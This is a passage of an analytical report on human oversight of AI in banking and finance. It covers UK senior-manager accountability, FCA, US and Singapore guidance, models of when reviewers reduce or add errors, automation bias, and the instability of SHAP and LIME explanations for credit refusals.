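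Mills's conclusions are also forecasts. He drew on 140 written submissions, meetings and panels. The firms that took part had an interest in keeping a regime they already knew how to comply with, and none argued for changing its model of accountability. Mills says the strain could ease if future models are less opaque, or if better tools for checking models before and after launch give managers firmer evidence that they acted reasonably.

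He also sees a use for personal liability if firms end up in a technological arms race. A firm chasing growth might treat regulatory fines as a cost of doing business, but a manager who could personally be fined or banned has more reason to resist. This works only if the manager thinks enforcement is likely.

The government wants to simplify the regime. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill that would remove the more prescriptive requirements from the statute. The bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July. The law firm expected it to become law by the end of 2026, but was unsure how political changes at Number 10 would affect it.

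### The FCA's autumn findings

In early 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year, covering consumer protection and the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that firms liked the FCA's long-standing promise not to write AI-specific rules but wanted guidance because they found it hard to work out how existing rules applied to new situations.

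The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. The FCA drew the examples from its supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind firms' use of AI, according to a media alert reproduced by Wraight (2026) in *Data Quality for AI Governance*. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reported the regulator's concern about firms' dependence on their suppliers. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported failings at more than 200 firms and quoted lawyers who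 warned that closer supervision and enforcement would follow. Some of these lawyers may advise firms facing enforcement, which would give them a commercial reason to expect it. But unclear accountability is a serious finding, because the UK has required firms for a decade to write down who is responsible for what.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected that the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported. Others had asked for more precision before the findings came out. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, supported the existing framework but wanted clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight", according to Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*. Some members of TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry,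 wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules only where there was evidence of a problem.

Examples of good and poor practice can help managers whose firms clearly match one. A firm that sees that it follows a poor practice knows it has to change, and one that already follows a good practice can cite it. Most managers are somewhere in between. A director of lending may want to know whether two minutes per file is enough for an underwriter to check an AI recommendation, or whether sampling one refusal in fifty would do, and an example from a firm with different customers will not answer either question.

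The FCA has a reason to be wary of giving numbers. If it said two minutes per file was enough, lenders would probably schedule two minutes even for files that need twenty, and a manager who had followed the rule could use it as a defence. The "reasonable steps" standard sets no fixed amount, so the FCA can expect more as tools improve. But managers learn what the standard required only when the FCA acts against one of them, and cautious ones may avoid useful systems as a result. Mills suggests that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would give firms more confidence to adopt autonomous AI.

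In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, and for technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the message to regulated firms was that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. For example, an adviser whose agent moves a client's pension into an unsuitable fund cannot pass responsibility for the move to the company that built the agent.

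### Model risk management, step by step

Banks were using mathematical models long before language models, and their regulators developed a method for controlling them. Under this method, called model risk management, a firm tests, approves, monitors and limits its models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the main US bank regulators, issued the best-known guidance on it in 2011, and banks in many other countries manage their models similarly.

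Suppose a bank wants to replace its scorecard for small-business loans with a machine-learning model. It first enters the model in an inventory, which records the model's purpose, owner, data and permitted uses. It also rates how much damage the model could do, and this rating determines how thorough the later checks will be. A model missing from the inventory gets none of these checks, which is a danger now that an employee can paste a customer's accounts into a chatbot.

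The developers then document the design and test it. They have to explain why they chose the data and the method, and where the model performs badly. For instance, if their records include few seasonal businesses, they should note that the model's predictions for ice-cream sellers are unreliable.

Next, people who did not build the model validate it. They check whether its logic makes sense, rerun tests and compare its predictions with what happened to real borrowers. The 2011 guidance calls for "effective challenge", which regulators say depends on competence, incentives and influence. Validators must know enough to find faults, their bonuses must not depend on the model launching on time, and they must have enough standing that developers act on their findings. The same expectations apply to models from outside suppliers, though the bank may have to rely more on testing outputs if the supplier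 keeps the design secret.

The bank then approves the model, usually with conditions. It might let the model decide alone on loans below £25,000, require an underwriter's decision above that, and exclude firms with less than two years of accounts. Through these conditions, model risk management determines whether a borrower gets a human decision. A committee sets the limits by weighing the model's error rates against the cost of underwriters' time, and applicants seldom learn what they are.

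Once the model is in use, bank staff monitor whether applicants still resemble the people in the training data and whether defaults match the predictions. They also study overrides, cases where a reviewer departed from the model's recommendation. The 2011 guidance treats a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a sign that the bank may need to rebuild the model. If underwriters keep lending to bakeries that the model rejected, and those bakeries repay, the bank has learned something that its tests missed. It can learn this only if underwriters see the rejected applications and feel free to override the model.

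Finally, the bank validates the model again after a significant change and retires it when a better one is available. Internal auditors check that everyone followed the process.

This method gives people a great deal of control over the model but does not settle how much control they have over any one decision. It also tends to reduce the reviewer's role over time, because the bank corrects the model when overrides reveal a fault. The reviewer then has fewer reasons to override the model, and the case for removing the reviewer becomes stronger.

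### What changed in the United States in 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a less prescriptive version. They directed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, because smaller banks had complained that examiners held them to standards designed for the largest banks. They also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules, and encouraged banks to concentrate on the models that matter most.

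The new version also has less force. Neither it nor the 2011 text is law, but examiners often treated the 2011 text as a list of requirements. The agencies now say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor control of models makes a bank unsafe or leads it to break the law.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, saying both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers more conventional machine learning, such as a model that predicts default. The agencies said they would ask the public for views on banks' use of AI, and that in the meantime banks should rely on their general risk management to control tools the guidance does not cover.

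The exclusion makes sense because the 2011 method suits a model that turns fixed inputs into a number, which validators can compare with what later happened. A language model that summarises a borrower's accounts produces text, may word it differently each time, and can make errors that default rates would not reveal. Applying the old tests to it could produce a lot of documentation but do little to improve safety. Mills makes a related point about the UK, that validation at a single point in time does not deal well with opaque models, invented facts or behaviour that changes after launch.

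But the exclusion leaves the more autonomous systems with less specific guidance. An American bank might use a conventional model to score applicants and an agent to collect their documents, resolve inconsistencies and send refusals. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent, which can do more on its own and could ruin an application by misreading a tax return. Federal lending law still requires the bank to give accurate reasons for any refusal the agent sends, but examiners have no shared guidance on how the bank should test the agent.

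The UK links model risk to personal responsibility more directly. A PRA supervisory statement that took effect in 2024 requires banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management. The PRA published it in 2023, before many banks were making serious use of generative AI. Mills wants the FCA and PRA to help firms move from occasional validation to continuous monitoring, with controls that detect when a system exceeds its expected bounds. He notes that smaller firms have other governance frameworks, which will also need to change.

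Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that issued material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with a different mandate and different legal tools, so a British manager has no single text to consult.

### International practice and Singapore's approach

In June 2026, the FSB proposed what it calls a menu of 12 "sound practices" for the use of AI by financial institutions, and invited comments until 22 July. The practices are meant to help boards and senior management govern AI across the institution and manage each system from development through to use. The human oversight they promote is therefore mainly oversight of systems by the people who run the institution. The FSB illustrates the practices with cases from real firms, including some that show how to apply a practice in proportion to the risk.

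The practices are optional and the FSB has no power to fine anyone, so their influence depends on national regulators adopting them. The FSB asked whether it had struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents, which the American agencies had set aside two months earlier.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed more specific guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all the financial institutions it supervises, from banks to fund managers, and would cover generative AI and AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stronger controls, which include human oversight, testing, explainability and monitoring.

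Because MAS's rating includes how much a firm relies on a system, more autonomous systems would need more oversight. A chatbot that suggests wording to an underwriter and an agent that sends out refusals might run on the same model, but the agent would need tighter control because the firm relies on it far more. A bank that removed its underwriters would have to reassess its AI system even if the software had not changed. MAS did not propose that a person approve every decision. Like the FCA, it left firms to judge how much oversight is enough.

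### Approval of each output or responsibility for the process

In May 2026 executives from the Bank of England and the FSB said that human approval of individual outputs is an inadequate way to control generative AI, according to the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They said institutions must instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have before using AI.

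This view rests largely on the limits of what an individual reviewer can see. Someone who approves letters to borrowers one at a time may catch a wrong name or an odd sentence, but will not notice that the letters as a group discourage older customers from applying again, or that quality fell after the supplier updated the model. The person responsible for the process can see both problems, and can change the prompt, the data or the supplier. A firm that has a reviewer check every output may also test the system less thoroughly, because it assumes the reviewer will catch any problems.

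Checking also takes a lot of staff time when volume is high. If a bank sends 200,000 AI-drafted letters a year and a proper check takes three minutes, it needs 10,000 hours of checking, or about six full-time employees who do nothing else. The bank will be tempted to cut each check to twenty seconds, but a check that short finds very little.

Two Hong Kong regulators have nevertheless required case-by-case checks. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers. That November the Securities and Futures Commission told investment firms that, in high-risk uses such as investment advice, a person should check the output for accuracy before it reaches the client.

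The best argument for checking every output is that a sound process still produces some wrong decisions. If 99% of the bank's letters are accurate, the manager may reasonably be satisfied, but 2,000 customers a year still get a letter that is wrong. By testing a sample, the firm can learn the error rate but not whether a particular customer's letter contains an invented repayment date. With generative AI, the next output may contain an error that nobody has seen before, and only a check of that output can stop it in time.

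Holding managers responsible for the process also comes too late to help the baker get an oven. UK and EU data protection law generally requires human review when a bank automates significant decisions. A bank with no staff who can judge an individual file could not provide that review, however well its managers ran the process.

A manager who is responsible for the whole process can still require approval of some outputs. Mills expects a compromise of this kind, based on risk and reversibility. The bank might check a sample of its routine letters and have an underwriter decide on each refusal of a business loan. The weakness is that the person who chooses where to put the checks also has to pay for them, so the regulator must be willing to question the choice.

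The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's rule applies only to the early stage, which suggests another compromise. A bank could have people approve every output at first, record what they change, and end the reviews once the reviewers rarely change anything. This works only if the reviewers were really checking, and a bank cannot tell whether they were from a record of near-total agreement, like that of the clerks who confirmed 98% of refusals.

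## When human review helps and when it fails, in theory

A person who reviews an AI's decisions will correct some of its mistakes and wrongly overturn some of the decisions it got right. Review makes a bank's decisions more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. This is hard when the AI is accurate, because nearly every decision the reviewer sees is already right.

### The error rate after review

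Suppose a lender's AI answers yes or no to every loan application and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer looks at each answer, corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong one always gives the right one. The remaining errors are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

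final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review therefore reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the AI is wrong 3% of the time, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors and overturns 2% of its correct answers. Out of 10,000 applications, the AI gets 300 wrong. The reviewer corrects 120 of these and misses 180, but also overturns 194 of the 9,700 correct answers. The lender ends up with 374 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 3% to 3.74%. Review would reduce errors only if the reviewer overturned less than about 1.24% of the correct answers.

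Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In this example, only 120 of 314 (38%) are. If the AI were worse, and wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer would cut the errors from 2,000 to 1,360. If it were wrong only 1% of the time, the break-even *f* would fall to 0.4%. A bank that buys a better model and keeps its old review procedure may therefore get worse results than the new model would give alone.

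A clerk who confirms everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate stays at 3%. This is lower than the conscientious reviewer's error rate in the example, but the clerk's review gives customers no protection.

Both kinds of mistake happen in practice. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, cites British police who greatly overestimated the accuracy of a facial recognition system, and American judges who overruled algorithms in ways that harmed defendants.

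### How readily a reviewer should object

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection theory to checking, separating people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones and their readiness to object. If missing an error and objecting to a correct answer are equally harmful, a reviewer should object only when the evidence in the file outweighs the odds that the AI is right. At an error rate of 3%, those odds are 97 to 3, so the evidence has to be at least about 32 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If missing an error is ten times as harmful as a mistaken objection, the evidence needs to be only about 3 times as likely.

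The reviewer in the example objects too readily. In the simplest version of the theory, someone with the same ability who used the best threshold for objecting would catch only 15% of the AI's errors but overturn 0.2% of its correct answers, for a final error rate of about 2.8%. More restraint would make the reviewer slightly useful instead of harmful, but a large improvement would require better information or more skill.

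### When the two kinds of error cost different amounts

Counting errors gives equal weight to lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose the AI approves 7,000 of the 10,000 applications and refuses 3,000, and the reviewer is equally good at checking approvals and refusals.

| | AI's errors | Corrected | Introduced | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 200 | 80 | 58 | 178 |
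| Wrong refusals | 100 | 40 | 136 | 196 |

Review prevents 22 bad loans and turns away 96 more good borrowers. If a bad loan loses the bank £10,000 and a good one would have earned it £1,000, the bank gains £124,000. Review is worth paying for if it costs less than £12.40 per file, even though it increases the number of errors.

These are the bank's costs, and whether review is worthwhile depends on whose losses are counted. A refused borrower may lose a home or a business, and little of that loss appears in the bank's accounts. If a regulator valued each wrong refusal at a quarter of the cost of a bad loan, the same review would do slightly more harm than good.

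### Two minutes per alert

Suppose a bank's AI flags 2,000 suspicious payments a day and recommends whether to freeze each account. Ten reviewers work seven hours each, which gives them 4,200 minutes, or 2.1 minutes per alert. In that time a reviewer must open the file, read it, decide and record a reason.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory to estimate how likely such a check is to find an error. If a file contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find one. With Lijo's illustrative average of five minutes, a reviewer who has 2.1 minutes finds about 34% of the errors. Finding 90% would take 11.5 minutes per alert, and the bank would need 55 reviewers. The model leaves out mistaken corrections, so it describes *d* but not *f*.

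Time pressure may also change how much people rely on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that, in theory, hurried people should rely on it more, but that some experiments found more reliance and others found less.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Training does not remove the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when most scans were healthy, clinicians missed cancers that they found when half the scans showed cancer.

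Adding reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed tests in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and taking the majority view of up to seven students raised the miss rate. Majority voting corrects scattered mistakes, but most of these students were making the same mistake.

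These experiments used images, and reviewing a loan file is a different sort of task. If the effect carries over, a bank that tests its reviewers on a batch of files in which half are wrong will overestimate the share of errors they catch at work. When errors are rare, people may also object less often to correct answers, which would lower *f* as well as *d*.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias has two forms. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or may follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in the file. In both cases the reviewer relies on the system's output instead of searching for evidence independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links the bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts, and says its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

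Experience can strengthen the habit of skipping checks. With an error rate of 3%, a reviewer who checks 100 files thoroughly will, on average, find nothing wrong in 97 of them, and skipping a check will usually have no consequence. In Lijo's model, a person who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of what it really is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. A manager who measures only speed will therefore reward reviewers who skip checks over those who do them.

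Bank reviewers who check only alerts cannot catch errors of the first form, because they never see the suspicious payments the AI failed to flag. Their *d* for those errors is zero, however carefully they work.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others required that officials keep their discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token reviewer. Officials with discretion tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. None of the policies defined "meaningful" precisely. They associated it with conditions such as understanding the algorithm and not depending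 on it, but these conditions either do not improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

In terms of the formula, Green claims that *ed* is usually smaller than (1 − *e*)*f*. This is an empirical claim that could be wrong for a particular bank. Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, an objection that would hold even if reviewers performed well. Suppose a bank would require an error rate of 1% before letting an AI decide alone, but accepts 3% because an underwriter will check its decisions. An excellent underwriter who catches 60% of errors and overturns only 0.5% of correct answers brings the rate down to about 1.7%. Review nearly halves the errors, but customers are still worse off than if the bank had required the 1% error rate from the model.

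Green's main legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a tool has no purpose if it must not change any decision, and that one good enough to change decisions needs a better safeguard than a warning to judges.

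Green would keep human reviewers but require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to approve the plan before the system went live. This process suits a financial regulator's own AI better than a bank's, because nobody expects the public to approve a private lender's credit model. The nearest equivalent for banks is independent validation, provided the validators test the human reviewers as well as the model.

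### The moral crumple zone

Human oversight can also misplace blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a moral crumple zone, the operator protects the system by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. The operators made the accident worse, but other people had created the conditions for their mistake.

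A reviewer with 2.1 minutes per alert is in a similar position. If the bank freezes an innocent customer's account, its records will name the reviewer, but not the executive who set the staffing level or the supplier that built the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists this use of a "human in the loop" to shift liability to users and contractors among the lessons that AI developers have failed to learn from past disasters. Rules that make senior managers personally responsible shift blame back to them, although a manager who cannot inspect a supplier's model may also be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

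### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. The table gives a banking example of each.

| Subject | Mistaken assumption | How it could fail in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A recession changes borrowers' behaviour, but the model scores them as before |
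| Technology | It will hand unusual cases to a person | The bakery behind the roadworks gets a confident refusal |
| Interaction | Automation does not affect human judgement | An underwriter who sees "refuse" looks for reasons to refuse |
| Interaction | A supervised decision is not automated | Clerks confirm 98% of refusals, and the bank calls them human decisions |
| Interaction | Reviewers have the authority to decide | Managers discourage overrides |
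| Interaction | People and machines work better together | The bank gets slower decisions and new errors |
| Interaction | Reviewers have the means to override | Confirming takes one click and correcting takes a form |
| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | A neat list of reasons makes a bad refusal look sound |
| Interaction | Oversight makes up for a poor system | The bank launches a weak model because staff will catch its errors |
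| People | Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told them when to intervene |
| People | They are able to do it | Attention fades after 300 sound alerts |
| People | They have the right intentions | Staff with a daily quota clear files without examining them |

The EDPS illustrates its list of assumptions with real failures. Advisers at Poland's public employment service could formally override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent automated demands for welfare repayments without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS chose these cases because oversight failed, so they show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often it is. They are most useful as a checklist for examiners.

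### Reviewing only some cases

One reply to these criticisms is to have people review only the cases where they are likely to help. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for when to review figures that software reads from bank statements and invoices. Review is worthwhile when the chance that the software is right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that a figure is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of the review and *L* is the loss from an error. If an error costs £1,000, a review costs £5 and 2% of reviewed figures are still wrong, staff should review any figure with less than a 97.5% chance of being right. If an error costs only £100, the threshold falls to 93%.

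Reviewing only some of the alerts helps only if they are well chosen. If the ten reviewers looked at half the alerts, they would have 4.2 minutes for each and, in Lijo's model, would find 57% of the errors in that half. They would catch more errors overall than before only if that half contained more than about 60% of all the errors. A model that is confident when it is wrong will select the wrong alerts for review.

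Customers can also help select which cases are reviewed. If applicants contest refusals mainly when they have good grounds, errors will be more common among contested cases. If 20% of contested refusals were wrong, a reviewer who corrected 40% of those could overturn up to 10% of the correct refusals without increasing the total number of errors. This supports the right to human review on request in UK and EU law, but Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that the harm has already happened by the time they do.

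### Planting errors and hiding the AI's answer

Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. The EDPS suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. A bank could estimate both *d* and *f* by mixing in files whose correct answer it already knows, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. Adding 100 such files to the day's 2,000 alerts would cut the time available for each from 2.1 minutes to 2.

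Planted errors may also keep people attentive. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They missed fewer real targets, without raising more false alarms, when the researchers added extra targets with feedback. Further experiments suggested that this works only if the planted targets closely resemble the real ones, so a bank that plants obvious arithmetic slips should not expect its staff to get better at spotting unusual businesses. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method also increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each scan.

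Walter argues that regulators should require tests of this kind for each high-risk use, comparing results under oversight with what would have happened without it, and should not rely on oversight that fails them. Green also asks for evidence that oversight works, so the two differ mainly over who should approve the system, although Walter presents his proposal as an alternative to Green's and says Green wants to abandon oversight.

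A bank can also stop the AI from influencing the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a person judge the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the two agree, the decision stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose the AI is right 97% of the time, each person is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The final error rate is then about 1.5%, half the AI's. The people need to be right only about 85% of the time for this arrangement to match the AI's accuracy, whereas a lone reviewer whose answer replaced the AI's would need to be right 97% of the time.

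The gain shrinks if people and the model make the same mistakes, which is likely when the model learned from those people's past decisions. The method also takes a lot of work, since someone must judge every case from scratch. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, none of them about lending, the second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases.

### Reasons other than accuracy

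Some reasons for wanting a human to decide do not depend on error rates. Green accepts that treating someone justly can require a person to consider their circumstances, that people find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm, and that automation can deprive them of a fair chance to challenge a decision. A baker who is refused a loan may reasonably want to explain to a person that roadworks reduced the bakery's sales, even if that person is no better than the model at predicting defaults.

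Some decisions also have no single correct answer, so there is no way to count errors. Whether to give a struggling borrower three more months depends partly on how patient a lender should be, and a model trained on repayments cannot determine that.

Accuracy still matters despite both points. In the first example, having a person review every application led to 74 extra mistakes, and most of the people harmed were good borrowers whom the AI had approved. A bank could avoid much of that harm by offering a hearing to refused applicants who want one and letting the AI's approvals stand.

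### What has to be measured

The formula needs accurate inputs, and *f* is the hardest to measure because small differences matter. About 90 planted errors are enough to estimate a *d* of 40% to within ten percentage points. Estimating an *f* of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 correct files, and the lender in the example needs that precision to tell 2% from the break-even 1.24%. The AI's own error rate is no easier to establish when it is low. Lonkar calculates that a firm would need 2,995 independent cases with no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

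A lender also needs to know whether reviewers do as well on a busy afternoon as in a test, whether their mistakes overlap with the model's, and whether having reviewers led it to accept a worse model. Wrong refusals are the hardest mistakes to identify, because someone who never received a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. The lender could identify them directly only by lending to a random sample of the people its AI wanted to refuse and accepting the losses.

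## What explanations and records can show a reviewer

A reviewer can check an AI's recommendation against the customer's file, but needs an explanation to see how the model used that file. With a simple points system, the calculation itself is the explanation. With more complex models, separate software estimates which facts affected the recommendation, and that estimate can change even when the model and the file stay the same.

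### Reason codes from a scorecard

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several facts, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. When the total is too low, the lender turns the factors that lost the applicant the most points into reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of residence". To find those factors, the lender must compare the applicant with other applicants. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the US rule on refusal notices, allows comparison with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants.

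Suppose the pass mark is 50 and an applicant scores 35.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Payment history | 15 | 19 | 25 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 35 | 51 | 57 |

The applicant lost the most points on time at address (8) when compared with people who just passed, but on payment history (10) when compared with everyone. A reviewer with the scorecard can see all the points that make up the score, so doesn't have to choose between these answers. The applicant sees only the reasons, and which one comes first depends on the comparison the lender uses.

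The CFPB also says that a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender must name the factors that actually mattered, even an odd one such as the age of the applicant's car. An accurate notice can therefore still leave the applicant puzzled.

### Shapley values

Many newer credit models combine hundreds of small decision trees or use neural networks. In these models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so a reviewer can't read off a fixed number of points for each fact. The usual remedy is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a 2017 method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. It uses an idea from game theory, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 proposal for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

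Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 10% without an applicant's income or payment history, 14% with income alone, 20% with history alone and 30% with both. If income is added first, it raises the prediction by 4 percentage points and history then raises it by 16. If history is added first, each raises it by 10. Averaging the two orders gives income 7 points and history 13, which together account for the rise from 10% to 30%.

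With more factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is its average contribution over every possible order:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when it is given only the factors in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*, which is one half for each set in the example.

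A model cannot run with a person's income missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a sample of other people and averages the predictions. The number of sets of factors doubles with each new factor. With 16 factors, an exact calculation needs 32,768 sets for each factor, so software often uses only a sample of the sets.

Shapley values do not predict what would happen if a fact changed. If a reviewer found that the income figure was wrong and discarded it, the predicted risk would fall 10 points, from 30% to 20%, although income's Shapley value is 7 points. The two numbers differ because income and history together add 6 points that neither adds alone, and the Shapley method splits those 6 points between them.

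### Different runs, different reasons

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and applicant, each time using a different sample of 100 people to fill in the values SHAP leaves out. For one refusal in a set of German loan records, one run ranked the loan's size, its length and the applicant's existing credit lines highest, while another ranked savings, the state of the current account and credit history highest. The model's confidence in its prediction was high both times.

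That case is extreme. With the same type of neural network, the factor that most often ranked first did so in about 96% of runs on the German records. On a larger set of 45,000 borrowers, the most common top factor ranked first in only 70% of runs, and pairs of runs disagreed about the top factor 43% of the time.

A lender could run SHAP several times and give only the reasons that recur. In one configuration, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or less than ten seconds each, so five runs for every refused applicant seems practical. Condensing the comparison sample into a few typical people makes the runs agree much more, but it can also make the explanations less accurate, so an auditor who checked only for agreement could prefer the worse method. With one simple decision tree, the top three factors differed markedly from those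 calculated with the full training data in 89% of the condensed explanations, against 6% for ordinary random samples.

Retraining the model can also change the reasons. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 versions of a model on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, varying only the random seed. The credit limit was the most important factor in 96 versions, while one mid-ranked factor took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79. This is fairly reassuring, since a notice with four reasons would rarely include a factor from the middle of the list. However, Lin and Wang ranked factors by importance across all customers, and the order for one applicant could vary more.

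Agreement between SHAP rankings also depends on the type of model. In a test on fraud detection, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) reports agreement of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a tree-based model, but only about 0.5 for two kinds of neural network.

### Different methods, different reasons

The main alternative to SHAP is LIME, which makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied both methods to a model built on 32,581 loan applications. The methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but only one of their top three. LIME's top factor, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. On the German records, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that the two methods shared six of their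 top ten factors.

It is also unclear whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, but *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found LIME to be the most stable method tested. The two papers may be measuring different kinds of stability.

Sometimes an explanation is unstable because the model is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that SHAP values can be stable only where the model's predictions are. In Pratama and Tseng's model, changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted risk by nearly 8 percentage points on average. An erratic explanation of such a model is a useful warning to a reviewer not to give the prediction much weight.

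### Factors that overlap or combine

SHAP can rank an important factor low when another factor already contains the same information. Pratama and Tseng used applications that include a loan grade from A to G, which partly reflects the applicant's past defaults. Their model relied on the grade, so SHAP ranked past defaults 16th of 17 factors, although they were among the strongest in a simpler model of the same data. A notice based on the SHAP ranking would probably omit past defaults. An applicant whose file mistakenly included someone else's default would then have no reason to check for the error.

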